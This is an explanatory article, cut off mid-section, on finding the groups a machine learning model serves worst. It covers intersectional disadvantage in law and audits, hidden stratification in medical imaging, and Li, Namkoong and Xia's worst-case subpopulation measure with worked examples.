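# Finding the people a machine learning model serves worst: intersectional disadvantage and searches that do not fix the groups in advance

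## Background: average accuracy, group comparisons and overlapping disadvantage

A machine learning model is a program that learns from past cases to make predictions about new ones, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, how much of a drug a patient needs, or whether an X-ray shows disease. Before putting a model to use, an evaluator normally runs it on a test set, which consists of cases with known answers that were not used in training, and reports how well it did on average. Subpopulation evaluation breaks that average down to show how well the model did for particular groups. Choosing the groups is difficult because the people a model serves worst may share a combination of traits that nobody has thought of as defining a group. Two lines of work, one in American anti-discrimination law and one in medical imaging, came to this problem separately.

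### Loss and its average

Loss is a number that measures how wrong the model was on one case. For a yes/no prediction, the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss over the test set is the error rate. Predictions of a quantity need a loss that depends on the size of the error. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses the example of a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and correct doses (on a square-root scale), so one large error can count for more than several small ones.

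An average weights each group by its size, and this is how a good average can hide a badly served minority. Suppose that 95% of the people in a test set belong to a majority for whom the model errs 4% of the time, and the other 5% to a minority for whom it errs 40% of the time. The overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.038 + 0.020 = 0.058,

which gives an accuracy of 94.2%. If the minority's error rate rose to 60%, overall accuracy would fall by a single percentage point. Training usually minimises the same average, so a small group's errors weigh as little there as they do in the evaluation. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that maximises a lender's total profit while turning down creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data carry the traces of redlining, the old practice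 of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

### The usual group comparisons

The standard remedy is to split the test set by an attribute such as sex or race and compute the results for each part. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, gives two reasons to do this: it can show that the model serves some patients worse than others, and it can expose technical faults, such as failure on images from one kind of recording device.

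Three measures are common. A group's error rate is the share of its members on whom the model is wrong. Its false positive rate is the share of members with a true answer of no for whom the model predicts yes. Its rate of favourable decisions is the share of members who get the loan or the interview, regardless of the true answer. Which measure matters depends on who is harmed by a mistake. A false positive in fraud detection means an innocent customer is accused, whereas in a clinic the worse mistake is often a false negative, which sends a sick patient home. Medical studies therefore report both sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the model catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears.

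Fairness researchers turn these measures into criteria by requiring them to be equal across groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out the main ones. Statistical parity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

where Ŷ is the model's decision, 1 means yes, and A is the protected attribute. Equalized odds asks for the same equality separately among people whose true answer is yes and among people whose true answer is no. In American employment practice a looser version of parity, the four-fifths rule, treats a group's selection rate as suspect when it falls below 80% of the rate for the best-placed group.

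The criteria can conflict. Suppose a lending model is never wrong, and 50% of applicants in one group and 20% in another would repay. Its error rate and false positive rate are zero in both groups, but it approves 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. The second rate is only 40% of the first, so the model fails the four-fifths rule. More generally, let t be the share of good payers the model approves, f the share of bad payers it approves, and p the share of good payers in the group. The approval rate is then tp + f(1 − p). If two groups have the same t and f but different p, their approval rates match only when t = f, which means the model cannot tell good payers from bad ones. An evaluator therefore has to choose a measure before asking who fares worst, and the answer may depend on that choice.

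In these formulas, A can stand for one trait or for several together, such as race and sex. But researchers have commonly compared groups by one attribute at a time, and the classic criticism of this practice comes from law.

### Crenshaw and *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) introduced intersectionality to criticize what she called the "single-axis framework" of American discrimination law. She argued that courts understood race discrimination through the experience of Black people who were otherwise privileged, typically men, and sex discrimination through the experience of white women, so both views left out Black women. Her leading example was a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors after a recession layoff at its St. Louis assembly plant in January 1974. The company laid people off by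 seniority, "last hired, first fired", and the women argued that this rule continued the effects of years in which the company had not hired Black women.

The numbers appear in the ruling on appeal by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. From 1970 to 1972 it took on just 17 Black women for production work, and in 1973 another 137, so that by the end of that year there were 155 among some 8,500 employees. The layoff reached workers hired after May 24, 1968. It cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, or by about a quarter, and it cost every Black woman at the plant her job except the janitor. (Crenshaw's retelling has the company hiring no Black women before 1964; the appeal ruling is the more exact on dates.)

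The trial court had declined to consider Black women as a group. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that the plaintiffs could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both", since a combination would amount to a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended. On sex, it reasoned that General Motors had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the seniority system could not be perpetuating past discrimination against women. But those women were white, including the ones who made seats and upholstery in the plant's cushion room. On race, the court accepted that the plaintiffs had stated a claim, but dismissed it without prejudice, leaving them free to bring it again. It suggested that they join a race discrimination suit already pending against the company, although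 they objected that theirs was not purely a race case. The court therefore did not decide whether the company had discriminated against Black workers.

The appeals court did "not subscribe entirely" to the decision's reasoning and upheld part of the outcome on other grounds, and Crenshaw herself notes that other courts held Black women to be protected. The decision is still an excellent example of a statistical mistake. The category "women" contained two groups with quite different hiring histories, and the court treated one group's history as the history of all the women.

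Another of Crenshaw's cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows that narrowing a comparison to the people who bear the harm also shrinks the evidence for it. The court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the company, so she had to prove discrimination in promotions from figures on Black women alone. The group was so small that promoting two more of its members to supervisor would have brought it up to the expected number, and the court declined to find a disparity. Every statistical method for finding such groups has the same problem.

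### Two separate claims

Crenshaw's article makes two separate claims, that harm can fall on a combination of traits and that such harm is not the sum of the harms that go with each trait. She writes that Black women often suffer "double-discrimination", the combined effect of practices that disadvantage by race and practices that disadvantage by sex, and that they sometimes suffer discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

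Health researchers have terms that distinguish these claims. *Languishing in the crossroad?*, a review of research on inequalities in mental health, defines the joint disparity as the gap between people with two disadvantages and people with neither. The referent disparities are the corresponding gaps for people with only one of the disadvantages. The excess intersectional disparity is the joint disparity minus both referent disparities. A large joint disparity is enough to support the claim about combinations, but the claim about sums requires an excess intersectional disparity.

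*The compounding burden of disability in Mexico* uses the 2020 census to report who lacked social security among 10.7 million people aged 15 and over. It starts with the rate for non-Indigenous men without a disability and adds the separate effects of being Indigenous, being female and having a disability. This predicts that 18.2% of Indigenous women with a disability would lack coverage. The actual figure was 19.8%, or 1.6 percentage points higher. Indigenous men with a disability were worse off, at 22.1%, but their rate was only 0.6 points above the prediction for their group. The group that most exceeds its predicted disadvantage may therefore not be the worst-off group, and an evaluator should know which of the two to look for.

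Researchers dispute how common such excesses are. According to *Understanding unequal ageing*, health differences between intersectional groups are typically large but come mostly from disadvantages that add up. Finding no excess does not refute intersectionality, it argues, because intersectionality is more a framework for understanding inequality than a single testable hypothesis. In *The Emergence of Intersectional Disadvantage*, O'Connor, Bright and Bruner (2018) take "non-additive" disadvantage to be the theory's characteristic claim, and report a worry that the theory lacks empirical content beyond its original examples, which were drawn from the lives of Black American women. They respond with simulations in which social groups bargain over a resource. People who belong to two minorities can end up specially disadvantaged even when everyone has the same preferences and abilities. The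 simulations show that the effect can arise under minimal conditions, but they cannot show how often it does in practice.

For evaluating a model, the claim about combinations matters most. Suppose that six unrelated traits each add three points to the error rate. Every one-attribute comparison then shows a gap of three points, which an evaluator might well dismiss, while people with all six traits face eighteen extra points of error, even with no excess beyond the sum of the separate effects. Where there is an excess, adding up the separate effects also gives the wrong answer for the combination. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) classes most AI research on intersectional groups as closer to the additive view. That seems a little unfair, because an error rate computed directly for Black women includes any excess, though it does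 not separate the excess from the other effects.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

Medical researchers found a related problem without starting from demographics. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, observed that a diagnostic label usually covers several visually and clinically distinct conditions. "Lung cancer", for instance, includes both solid and subsolid tumours. They called the presence of such unrecognised subsets in the data "hidden stratification". A model may do much worse on these subsets than its overall score suggests.

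One example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the cases a model had missed noticed that many had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The model's overall AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case with the disease above a randomly chosen case without it, was 0.87 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The model seems to have relied heavily on the drain, and so did worse on untreated patients, for whom the condition can be fatal.

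A hip fracture model had a milder form of the same problem. It caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subsets. A specialist can write a fuller list of subtypes and label the test set accordingly, but this works only for subtypes the specialist thinks of. Someone can inspect the model's errors for patterns, as happened with the drains, but the result depends heavily on that person's skill at noticing them. Or a clustering algorithm can group similar cases, and the evaluator can compare error rates between clusters. Clustering worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. It barely separated the known subtypes on X-rays of limbs.

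Later work suggests that richer records do not solve the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) argues that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays with more than 80 recorded factors. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups built from the recorded factors, but from 0.61 to about 0.9 across 15 groups that a clustering algorithm found.

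The group with 0.61 accuracy may reflect the model's behaviour as much as any kind of patient, because the clustering used the model's own predictions as an input. In that group the model called almost every case positive, so it correctly identified 98% of enlarged hearts but only 2% of normal ones. The proportion of enlarged hearts also varied between clusters, from 8% to 61%, which by itself changes accuracy. AUC does not depend on that proportion, so it gives a fairer comparison. The clusters also varied more in AUC (0.67 to 0.89) than the groups based on recorded factors (0.82 to 0.88). Most medical devices get far less scrutiny than this. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 1% with information on socioeconomic factors.

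### Listing the groups or searching for them

An evaluator can look for the people a model serves badly in two ways. The first is to list groups before looking at the model's errors and compute a result for each. These groups can combine traits, as in the 2018 Gender Shades study of commercial face-analysis software, which crossed skin tone with gender. Predefined groups have names, and anyone can check the figures. But someone has to think of each group beforehand, and Li and colleagues argue that intersectionality makes this hard because it often takes a complicated mix of variables to identify the worst-affected people.

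The second way, which they propose, settles less in advance. The evaluator chooses a minimum size, such as 5% of the population, and the core attributes, which are the variables that may be used to form a subpopulation. These attributes can be demographic, like age and income, or describe the task, like the length of a text the model has to process. A search then looks for the subpopulation of at least that size on which the model does worst, whether or not that subpopulation has a name. The choice of attributes still matters a great deal. If nobody has recorded which patients have a chest drain, and no core attribute reflects it, the search will miss those patients just as a fixed list would.

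## Why a fixed list of groups misses the people served worst

An evaluator can correctly measure a model's results for every group on a fixed list and still miss the people the model serves worst. The listed groups may be so broad that good and bad results average out inside them, or the trait that matters may not be on the list. A longer list helps with both problems, but the number of groups soon becomes too large for the available data.

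### Disadvantages that cancel out

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that looks fair by race and by gender while rejecting every Black woman. Suppose half of a population is Black and half is white, and each race is half men and half women. The model accepts all Black men and white women, and nobody else.

| Share accepted | Men | Women | Men and women together |
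|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who lists races and genders separately reads only the bottom row and the right-hand column, where every figure is 50%. Statistical parity holds exactly for each attribute but fails as badly as possible for the combinations. Error rates can also hide the problem. If half the people in each of the four groups deserve acceptance, the model rejects every deserving Black woman but only 50% of deserving people in each race and each gender. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering" and point out that it can happen unintentionally.

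Listing the four combinations would expose this model, but a third trait can hide the same problem again. Suppose half the people in each of the four groups have a disability, and the model accepts only people who fit exactly one or all three of the descriptions "Black", "female" and "disabled". It accepts Black women with a disability and rejects those without one, so Black women as a whole have an acceptance rate of 50%. Every other combination of two traits has the same rate. The rates of 100% and 0% appear only in the eight three-way groups, so checking every pair would not reveal them.

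Exact cancellation requires an evenly balanced population and a rather contrived model. Still, Kearns and colleagues found similar violations using standard learning methods on real data. Partial cancellation, which can make a large gap look tolerable, is probably the more common danger.

### Gender Shades

In the best-known real case, comparisons on one attribute at a time showed gaps but badly understated the worst one. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female (*Gender Shades*, 2018).

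Existing test sets were of little use for this. In one US government collection of 500 people, 4.4%, or about 22, were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and whose populations contrasted in skin colour. A dermatologist gave each face one of the six Fitzpatrick types, a standard medical scale of skin colour, and the researchers grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker". The error rates were as follows.

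| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

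Error rates for a single attribute can mislead. Face++ had a 16.5% error rate on darker-skinned faces, but nearly all of those errors were on women, and it did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. In each of the three services, darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors.

The separate effects of gender and skin tone do not add up to their combined effect here either. Adding them to the error rate for lighter-skinned men, as in the Mexican census example, gives predicted error rates for darker-skinned women of 7.7% at Microsoft, 5.9% at Face++ and 18.8% at IBM. The actual rates are higher by 13.1, 28.6 and 15.9 percentage points respectively, and these differences are the excess intersectional disparity.

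To check whether the generally lower quality of the African parliaments' photographs explained the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and pose and included both skin groups. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits were on darker-skinned women. They do not conclude that skin colour alone was the cause, because darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the vendors' training data.

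### Later audits of face analysis

These figures describe software from 2017. When Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, did much worse on the same group, with error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% respectively.

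It is less clear whether the gains reached people outside the test set. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 6,579 professional cricketers and tested Microsoft, Face++ and Amazon on them. All three services were at least 99% accurate on CelebSET, an older collection of celebrity faces. On the cricketers, they were still about 99% accurate for men from all regions. For women, Face++ was 89.68% accurate on players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, but only 61.25% accurate on players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies. Between the same two regions, accuracy for women fell from 96.26% to 88.35% for Microsoft and from 95.37% to 82.11% for Amazon. Region is only a rough stand-in for skin colour, and the collection has just 931 women, so the comparison with Gender Shades is loose. Still, the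 results suggest that a vendor can do well on the groups an audit lists and serve a closely related group badly.

In *CIFA* (August 2026), Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues extended the list of groups beyond demographics. They trained two standard image models to classify gender on three public face collections, then measured accuracy on combinations of demographic attributes, such as race and age, and features of the photograph, such as lighting, image quality and eyeglasses. On one collection, UTKFace, ResNet-50 was 92.34% accurate overall. Its accuracy fell to 86.59% in bright lighting, the worst single photographic condition, and to 65.91% for the worst combination of demographic and photographic attributes.

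That last figure is what 29 correct answers out of 44 would give, so the group may be very small, and the lowest score among many small groups will be low partly through bad luck. Aslam and colleagues guard against this by ignoring groups below a minimum size, but that may also hide groups the model serves badly. On another collection, CelebA, the finer list of groups missed a weakness that the coarser one showed. The same model was 89.31% accurate on blurry photographs, yet the worst combination reported was 91.43%. A group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so some part of the blurry photographs must have scored 89.31% or lower. Presumably the parts were too small to count, or blur was not among the attributes combined.

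### How the number of groups grows

Each attribute an evaluator adds multiplies the number of groups. With k yes/no attributes, there are 2^k full combinations, which specify an answer for every attribute. But a badly served group may depend on only some of the attributes, as with Black women of any age. Each attribute can then be yes, no or ignored, which gives 3^k − 1 groups, excluding the whole population (every attribute ignored).

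| Yes/no attributes | Full combinations | Groups using any of the attributes | Average people per full combination, in a test set of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 242 | 313 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,400 | 0.01 |

The number of groups grows faster when attributes have more than two values. Gender Shades would have had 12 groups instead of four if it had kept the six skin types separate, and adding three age bands would have made 36. The average group size overstates how many people the smallest groups contain, because traits are unevenly spread and a group defined by several rare traits may contain nobody.

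Computation is also a problem. A short list of groups is quick to check because each group takes a single average. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation among all groups defined by combinations of attributes is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary learning methods often find one in practice.

An evaluator cannot avoid choosing groups by requiring equal results for every conceivable one. Kearns and colleagues observe that any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong. The error rate in that group is 100%, but the evaluator learns from this only that the model makes mistakes. Some rule has to limit which groups count, and a fixed list is one fairly drastic way to do so.

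### Where to cut a continuous attribute

Income, age and blood pressure have no natural groups, so a fixed list has to divide them at chosen cut-points. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, cites a finding that image classifiers recognise household items better in high-income homes than in low-income ones. If accuracy rises steadily with income, almost any cut-point will show a gap, but a drop in accuracy only in the middle of the range is much easier to miss.

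Suppose a model errs on 5% of people in general but on 25% of those between the 45th and 55th percentiles of income, perhaps because they earn slightly too much for a benefit that the model treats as a sign of need. The gap an evaluator reports then depends on the bands:

- Two halves, cut at the median, each contain half of the affected people. Both have an error rate of 7%, and the gap is zero.
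- Three equal bands give 5%, 11% and 5%.
- Ten equal bands give 15% in the fifth and sixth and 5% elsewhere, because the line at the median still splits the affected people in two.

Even ten bands understate the problem by 10 points, and crossing them with other attributes would multiply the number of groups by ten.

The face studies made choices of this kind. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped six skin types into two, partly to reduce the effect of one-step labelling errors, and chose countries at opposite ends of the scale so that few faces would fall near the boundary between the two groups. They also note that the Fitzpatrick scale is skewed towards lighter skin, with three of its six types covering people perceived as white, so "darker" has to cover most of the world's variation. Aslam and colleagues divided brightness and sharpness into low, medium and high. Li and colleagues avoid cut-points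 by allowing core attributes to be continuous, and illustrate why this is needed with warfarin dosing errors that vary with age and race together.

### Groups outside the demographic list

A demographic list, however finely divided, may leave out the traits that matter. The chest drain in the X-ray study was one such trait. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (August 2026) compared demographic and non-demographic traits directly, using forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress over one to four years. Each forecast came with a band of values, calibrated on other patients so that it should contain the true measurements 90% or 95% of the time.

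The researchers used two groups, of 400 and 658 patients, and two forecasting models. For nearly every attribute, they named the highest-risk group before looking at the results. Some were clinical, such as carriers of APOE4, a gene variant linked to the disease, or patients with severe symptoms, and others were demographic, such as people aged 80 or over. Bands calibrated on everyone fell short of their target coverage by an average of 6.1 percentage points for the clinical groups (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9) and 0.0 points for the demographic ones (−1.9 to 1.7). With a 90% target, for example, one model's bands covered 90.6% of men's visits but only 82.5% of visits by patients who scored above 4 on a dementia severity scale.

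Demographic checks were still worth doing here. Coverage fell short by about 5 points for people aged 80 and over and by up to 9 points for those with 12 years of education or less, but the average was zero because other demographic groups did better than the target. The clinical shortfalls appear to have been more consistent, and an evaluator with only a demographic list would have missed them.

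Combinations of groups did even worse. When Zhong and colleagues pooled their calibration data, bands with a 90% target held for 86.2% of visits by APOE4 carriers, 75.0% of visits by patients with severe symptoms and 63.6% of visits by patients in both groups. Only about a dozen cases were available to calibrate a separate band for patients in both groups.

Using a separate band for each listed group, the natural remedy, can make coverage worse when groups are this small. For people with two copies of APOE4, it cut coverage from 86.7% to 55.6%. This happens because a band as wide as the largest error among n earlier patients covers the next similar patient with probability n/(n + 1), so reaching 90% coverage takes nine earlier patients and reaching 95% takes 19.

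### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 writes a list of intersectional groups into a legal rule. It forbids employers to use an automated tool for employment decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received certain notices. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), which requires auditors to calculate a selection rate for each race, ethnicity and sex category that employers report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the rule's enactment date as July 5, 2023.

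The auditor then divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category, which gives an "impact ratio" like the one in the four-fifths rule. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, this applies to race and ethnicity, to sex and to the intersectional categories. When the city adopted the rule, the federal form had seven race and ethnicity categories and two sexes, which makes 14 crossed groups. This audit would detect the model that accepts only Black men and white women, since the impact ratio for Black women would be zero, but not the version that adds disability.

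According to Seyfarth, another law firm, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations omit because their race or sex is unknown. The exception for small groups makes statistical sense, because one or two extra hires can greatly change the ratio for a very small group, as they would have in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*. But the threshold depends only on a group's share of the data, however many people are in the group. In an audit of 200,000 applications, the auditor could leave out a group of 3,999, which is plenty for a reliable estimate.

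A tool can also do well on the listed groups and fail on others. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. Local Law 144's categories do not include role. If a tool favours white applicants for one job and Black applicants for another, its overall rates for the two groups can match, much as the rates for men and women did in Kearns and colleagues' example.

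The law was still in place in autumn 2026. In September, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) described it as the first of its kind in the country. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from DCWP, which has gained money and staff under a new commissioner. That warning was about the department's work in general, so it is only indirect evidence about enforcement on hiring tools.

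### The case for fixed lists

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) note in *FairSelect* that most fairness methods are still evaluated along single demographic axes, so even a short list of crossed groups like New York's would be an improvement. Such lists also have advantages over an open search.

Groups fixed in advance match the law. A regulator or a court can act on a low selection rate for Black women, whereas no American discrimination statute protects people for having incomes near the median. Such groups are also easy to explain. A job applicant can understand a selection rate for women over 40, but perhaps not one for a group that an algorithm assembled from a dozen variables.

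A short, fixed list of groups also makes the statistics simpler. Suppose a model treats everyone alike and an evaluator tests each group separately, accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Testing four groups will produce 0.2 false alarms on average, while testing all 59,048 groups definable from ten yes/no attributes will produce about 2,950. A long search therefore needs much larger corrections for chance, which make real disparities harder to establish. Zhong and colleagues limited this problem by naming their high-risk groups in advance.

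A fixed list also lets people hold a vendor to account over time. Buolamwini and Raji could show that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had improved because they measured the same four groups on the same faces as the first audit. An evaluator who ran a new search each year might find a different group every time, and would still need the old list to tell whether results had improved for darker-skinned women.

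## Defining the worst case over every group above a minimum size

A search over all groups needs an exact rule for which groups count and how to score them. Li and colleagues presented one in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and later published a fuller account in *Mathematics of Operations Research*. The evaluator chooses the core attributes Z and the minimum size α. The worst-case subpopulation performance is the model's highest average loss on any group that is defined by those attributes and contains at least a share α of the population. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) had already trained models against a worst case of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. Li and colleagues have the more modest aim of measuring the worst case for an existing model, but their method works for models of any size.

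### Which groups count, and how to score them

Let P be the distribution of the core attributes in the whole population. A group whose attributes have the distribution Q counts as a subpopulation if

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′ for some a ≥ α,

where a is the group's share of the population and Q′ is the distribution among everyone else. With α at 20%, all the women in a population would qualify. So would a group made up of half the women over 60 and a third of the men under 30, provided that together they came to a fifth of the population.

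In other words, no combination of attributes may be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in the population. At α = 20% the limit is five times, so a combination shared by 3% of the population can be shared by at most 15% of the group.

Each group also needs a score. For people with attribute values z, the conditional risk is

μ(z) = E[loss | Z = z],

the model's expected loss for everyone with those values. If Z consists of age, sex and income, all low-income women of 62 have the same conditional risk, including the ones the model happened to get right. A group's score is the average of its members' conditional risks. If the score used each person's own loss instead, the worst group would be a collection of the model's mistakes, which is the uninformative result that Kearns and colleagues warned about. The worst-case subpopulation performance is the highest score of any qualifying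 group:

W(α) = max over Q of E_Q[μ(Z)].

W(α) is a level of loss, whereas most fairness criteria measure gaps between groups. A model that errs on 30% of people in every group has no gap, but its W(α) is 30% for every α. Li and colleagues connect this with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement under which the worst-off group does best.

### Sorting instead of searching

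There are infinitely many such groups if an attribute is continuous, and usually too many to list if it is not. An evaluator who knows everyone's conditional risk can find the worst group without checking each one. Suppose a group leaves out someone whose conditional risk is higher than that of one of its members. Swapping the two raises the group's average and keeps its size the same, so that group was not the worst. If a group is larger than α, dropping its lowest-risk members until its share is α never lowers the average. The worst group is therefore the share α of the population with the highest conditional risks, and W(α) is the average of those risks. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, and describes the average loss on a portfolio in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

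Sorting by risk also removes the need for cut-points. In the earlier example, where the model performs poorly for people near the median income, even ten income bands understated their 25% error rate. With income percentile as the core attribute and α at 10%, the tail average is 25%, because the affected people come first in the sort wherever they are on the income scale.

Li and colleagues do the calculation with an equivalent formula, known as the dual:

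W(α) = min over η of { η + E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] / α }.

Here η (eta) is a trial cut-off, and (μ(Z) − η)₊ is the amount by which a person's conditional risk exceeds it, or zero if it does not. To see why the formula works, pick any cut-off and any qualifying group:

- The group's average risk is at most η plus the group's average excess over η.
- The total excess in the group cannot be larger than the total excess in the population. Since the group makes up at least a share α, its average excess is at most E[(μ(Z) − η)₊]/α.
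- Every η therefore gives a ceiling on every group's average. When η is the risk level that divides the worst α share from the rest, the worst group contains all of the excess and nobody below the cut-off, so the ceiling is exactly W(α).

The practical gain is that the evaluator has to search for only one number, η.

### A worked example

Suppose the core attributes of a yes/no model form five combinations, labelled A to E.

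| Combination | Share of population | Error rate | Contribution to the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4% | 1.6 points |
| B | 30% | 6% | 1.8 points |
| C | 15% | 12% | 1.8 points |
| D | 10% | 20% | 2.0 points |
| E | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 8.7% | 8.7 points |

With α at 10%, the worst group is all of E and half of D, and its average error rate is (5 × 30 + 5 × 20)/10 = 25%. With α at 20%, it is all of E, all of D and a third of C:

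(5 × 30 + 10 × 20 + 5 × 12)/20 = 410/20 = 20.5%.

The group can include any third of C, since everyone in C has the same conditional risk, but it must include only a third. Averaging over everyone at or above the 12% cut-off would include all of C, which would enlarge the group to 30% of the population and give 17.7%.

The dual formula handles this. At η = 12%, only D and E exceed the cut-off, by 8 and 18 percentage points. The average excess over the whole population is 0.10 × 8 + 0.05 × 18 = 1.7 points. Dividing by 0.20 gives 8.5, and adding the 12 gives 20.5%, as before. Other cut-offs give higher figures, such as 21.5% at η = 10% and 21.25% at η = 15%, so the minimum is at η = 12%.

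Repeating the calculation for other sizes gives a curve that falls from the error rate of the worst combination to the overall average.

| Minimum size α | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error rate W(α) | 30% | 25% | 20.5% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 13% | 8.7% |

This can change which model an evaluator prefers. Suppose a second model errs on 10% of people in each of the five combinations. Its average error is 10%, worse than the first model's 8.7%, but its worst-case error is also 10% at every minimum size. That is lower than the first model's worst-case error for any minimum size below about 78%.

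With only five combinations, an evaluator could read the 30% for E from the first table and would hardly need the formula. The tail average is more useful when there are thousands of combinations, most of them too small to report separately, or when the attributes are continuous. Its drawback is that E, D and a third of C may have nothing in common except that the model does badly on them. Li and colleagues accept that the measure may be too conservative where some attribute values naturally belong together, because it ignores these groupings.

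### The robustness certificate

An evaluator who finds it hard to settle on a size can fix the highest tolerable loss instead, and report the smallest size at which the model meets it:

α* = the smallest α for which W(α) ≤ the limit.

Suppose the limit in the example is an error rate of 15%. The curve passes 15% somewhere between α = 30% and α = 40%. In that range the worst group contains all of C, D and E, which contribute 5.3 points of error, and some people from B, who have an error rate of 6%. So α* solves

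[5.3 + 6(α − 0.30)]/α = 15,

which gives α* = 3.5/9, or about 39%. Any group that the attributes can form and that contains at least 39% of the population has an average error rate within the limit.

Li and colleagues call α* a certificate of robustness. A small value is good because even small groups are then within the limit, whereas a large value means that the model can fail groups that make up much of the population. If the overall average exceeds the limit, no group size meets it and the model gets no certificate. If even the worst combination is within the limit, α* is zero.

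Only D and E, who make up 15% of the population, have error rates above the limit, so an α* of 39% is not the share of people the model serves unacceptably. The 39% group has an average error rate of exactly 15% and consists of D, E, all of C and part of B (about nine percentage points of the population). Most of its members have conditional risks below the limit, but D and E pull up the average. An evaluator could usefully report both α* and the share of people whose error rates are above the limit.

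### Choosing the core attributes

Adding an attribute to Z can raise the worst case but cannot lower it, because every group that the old attributes could form is still included.

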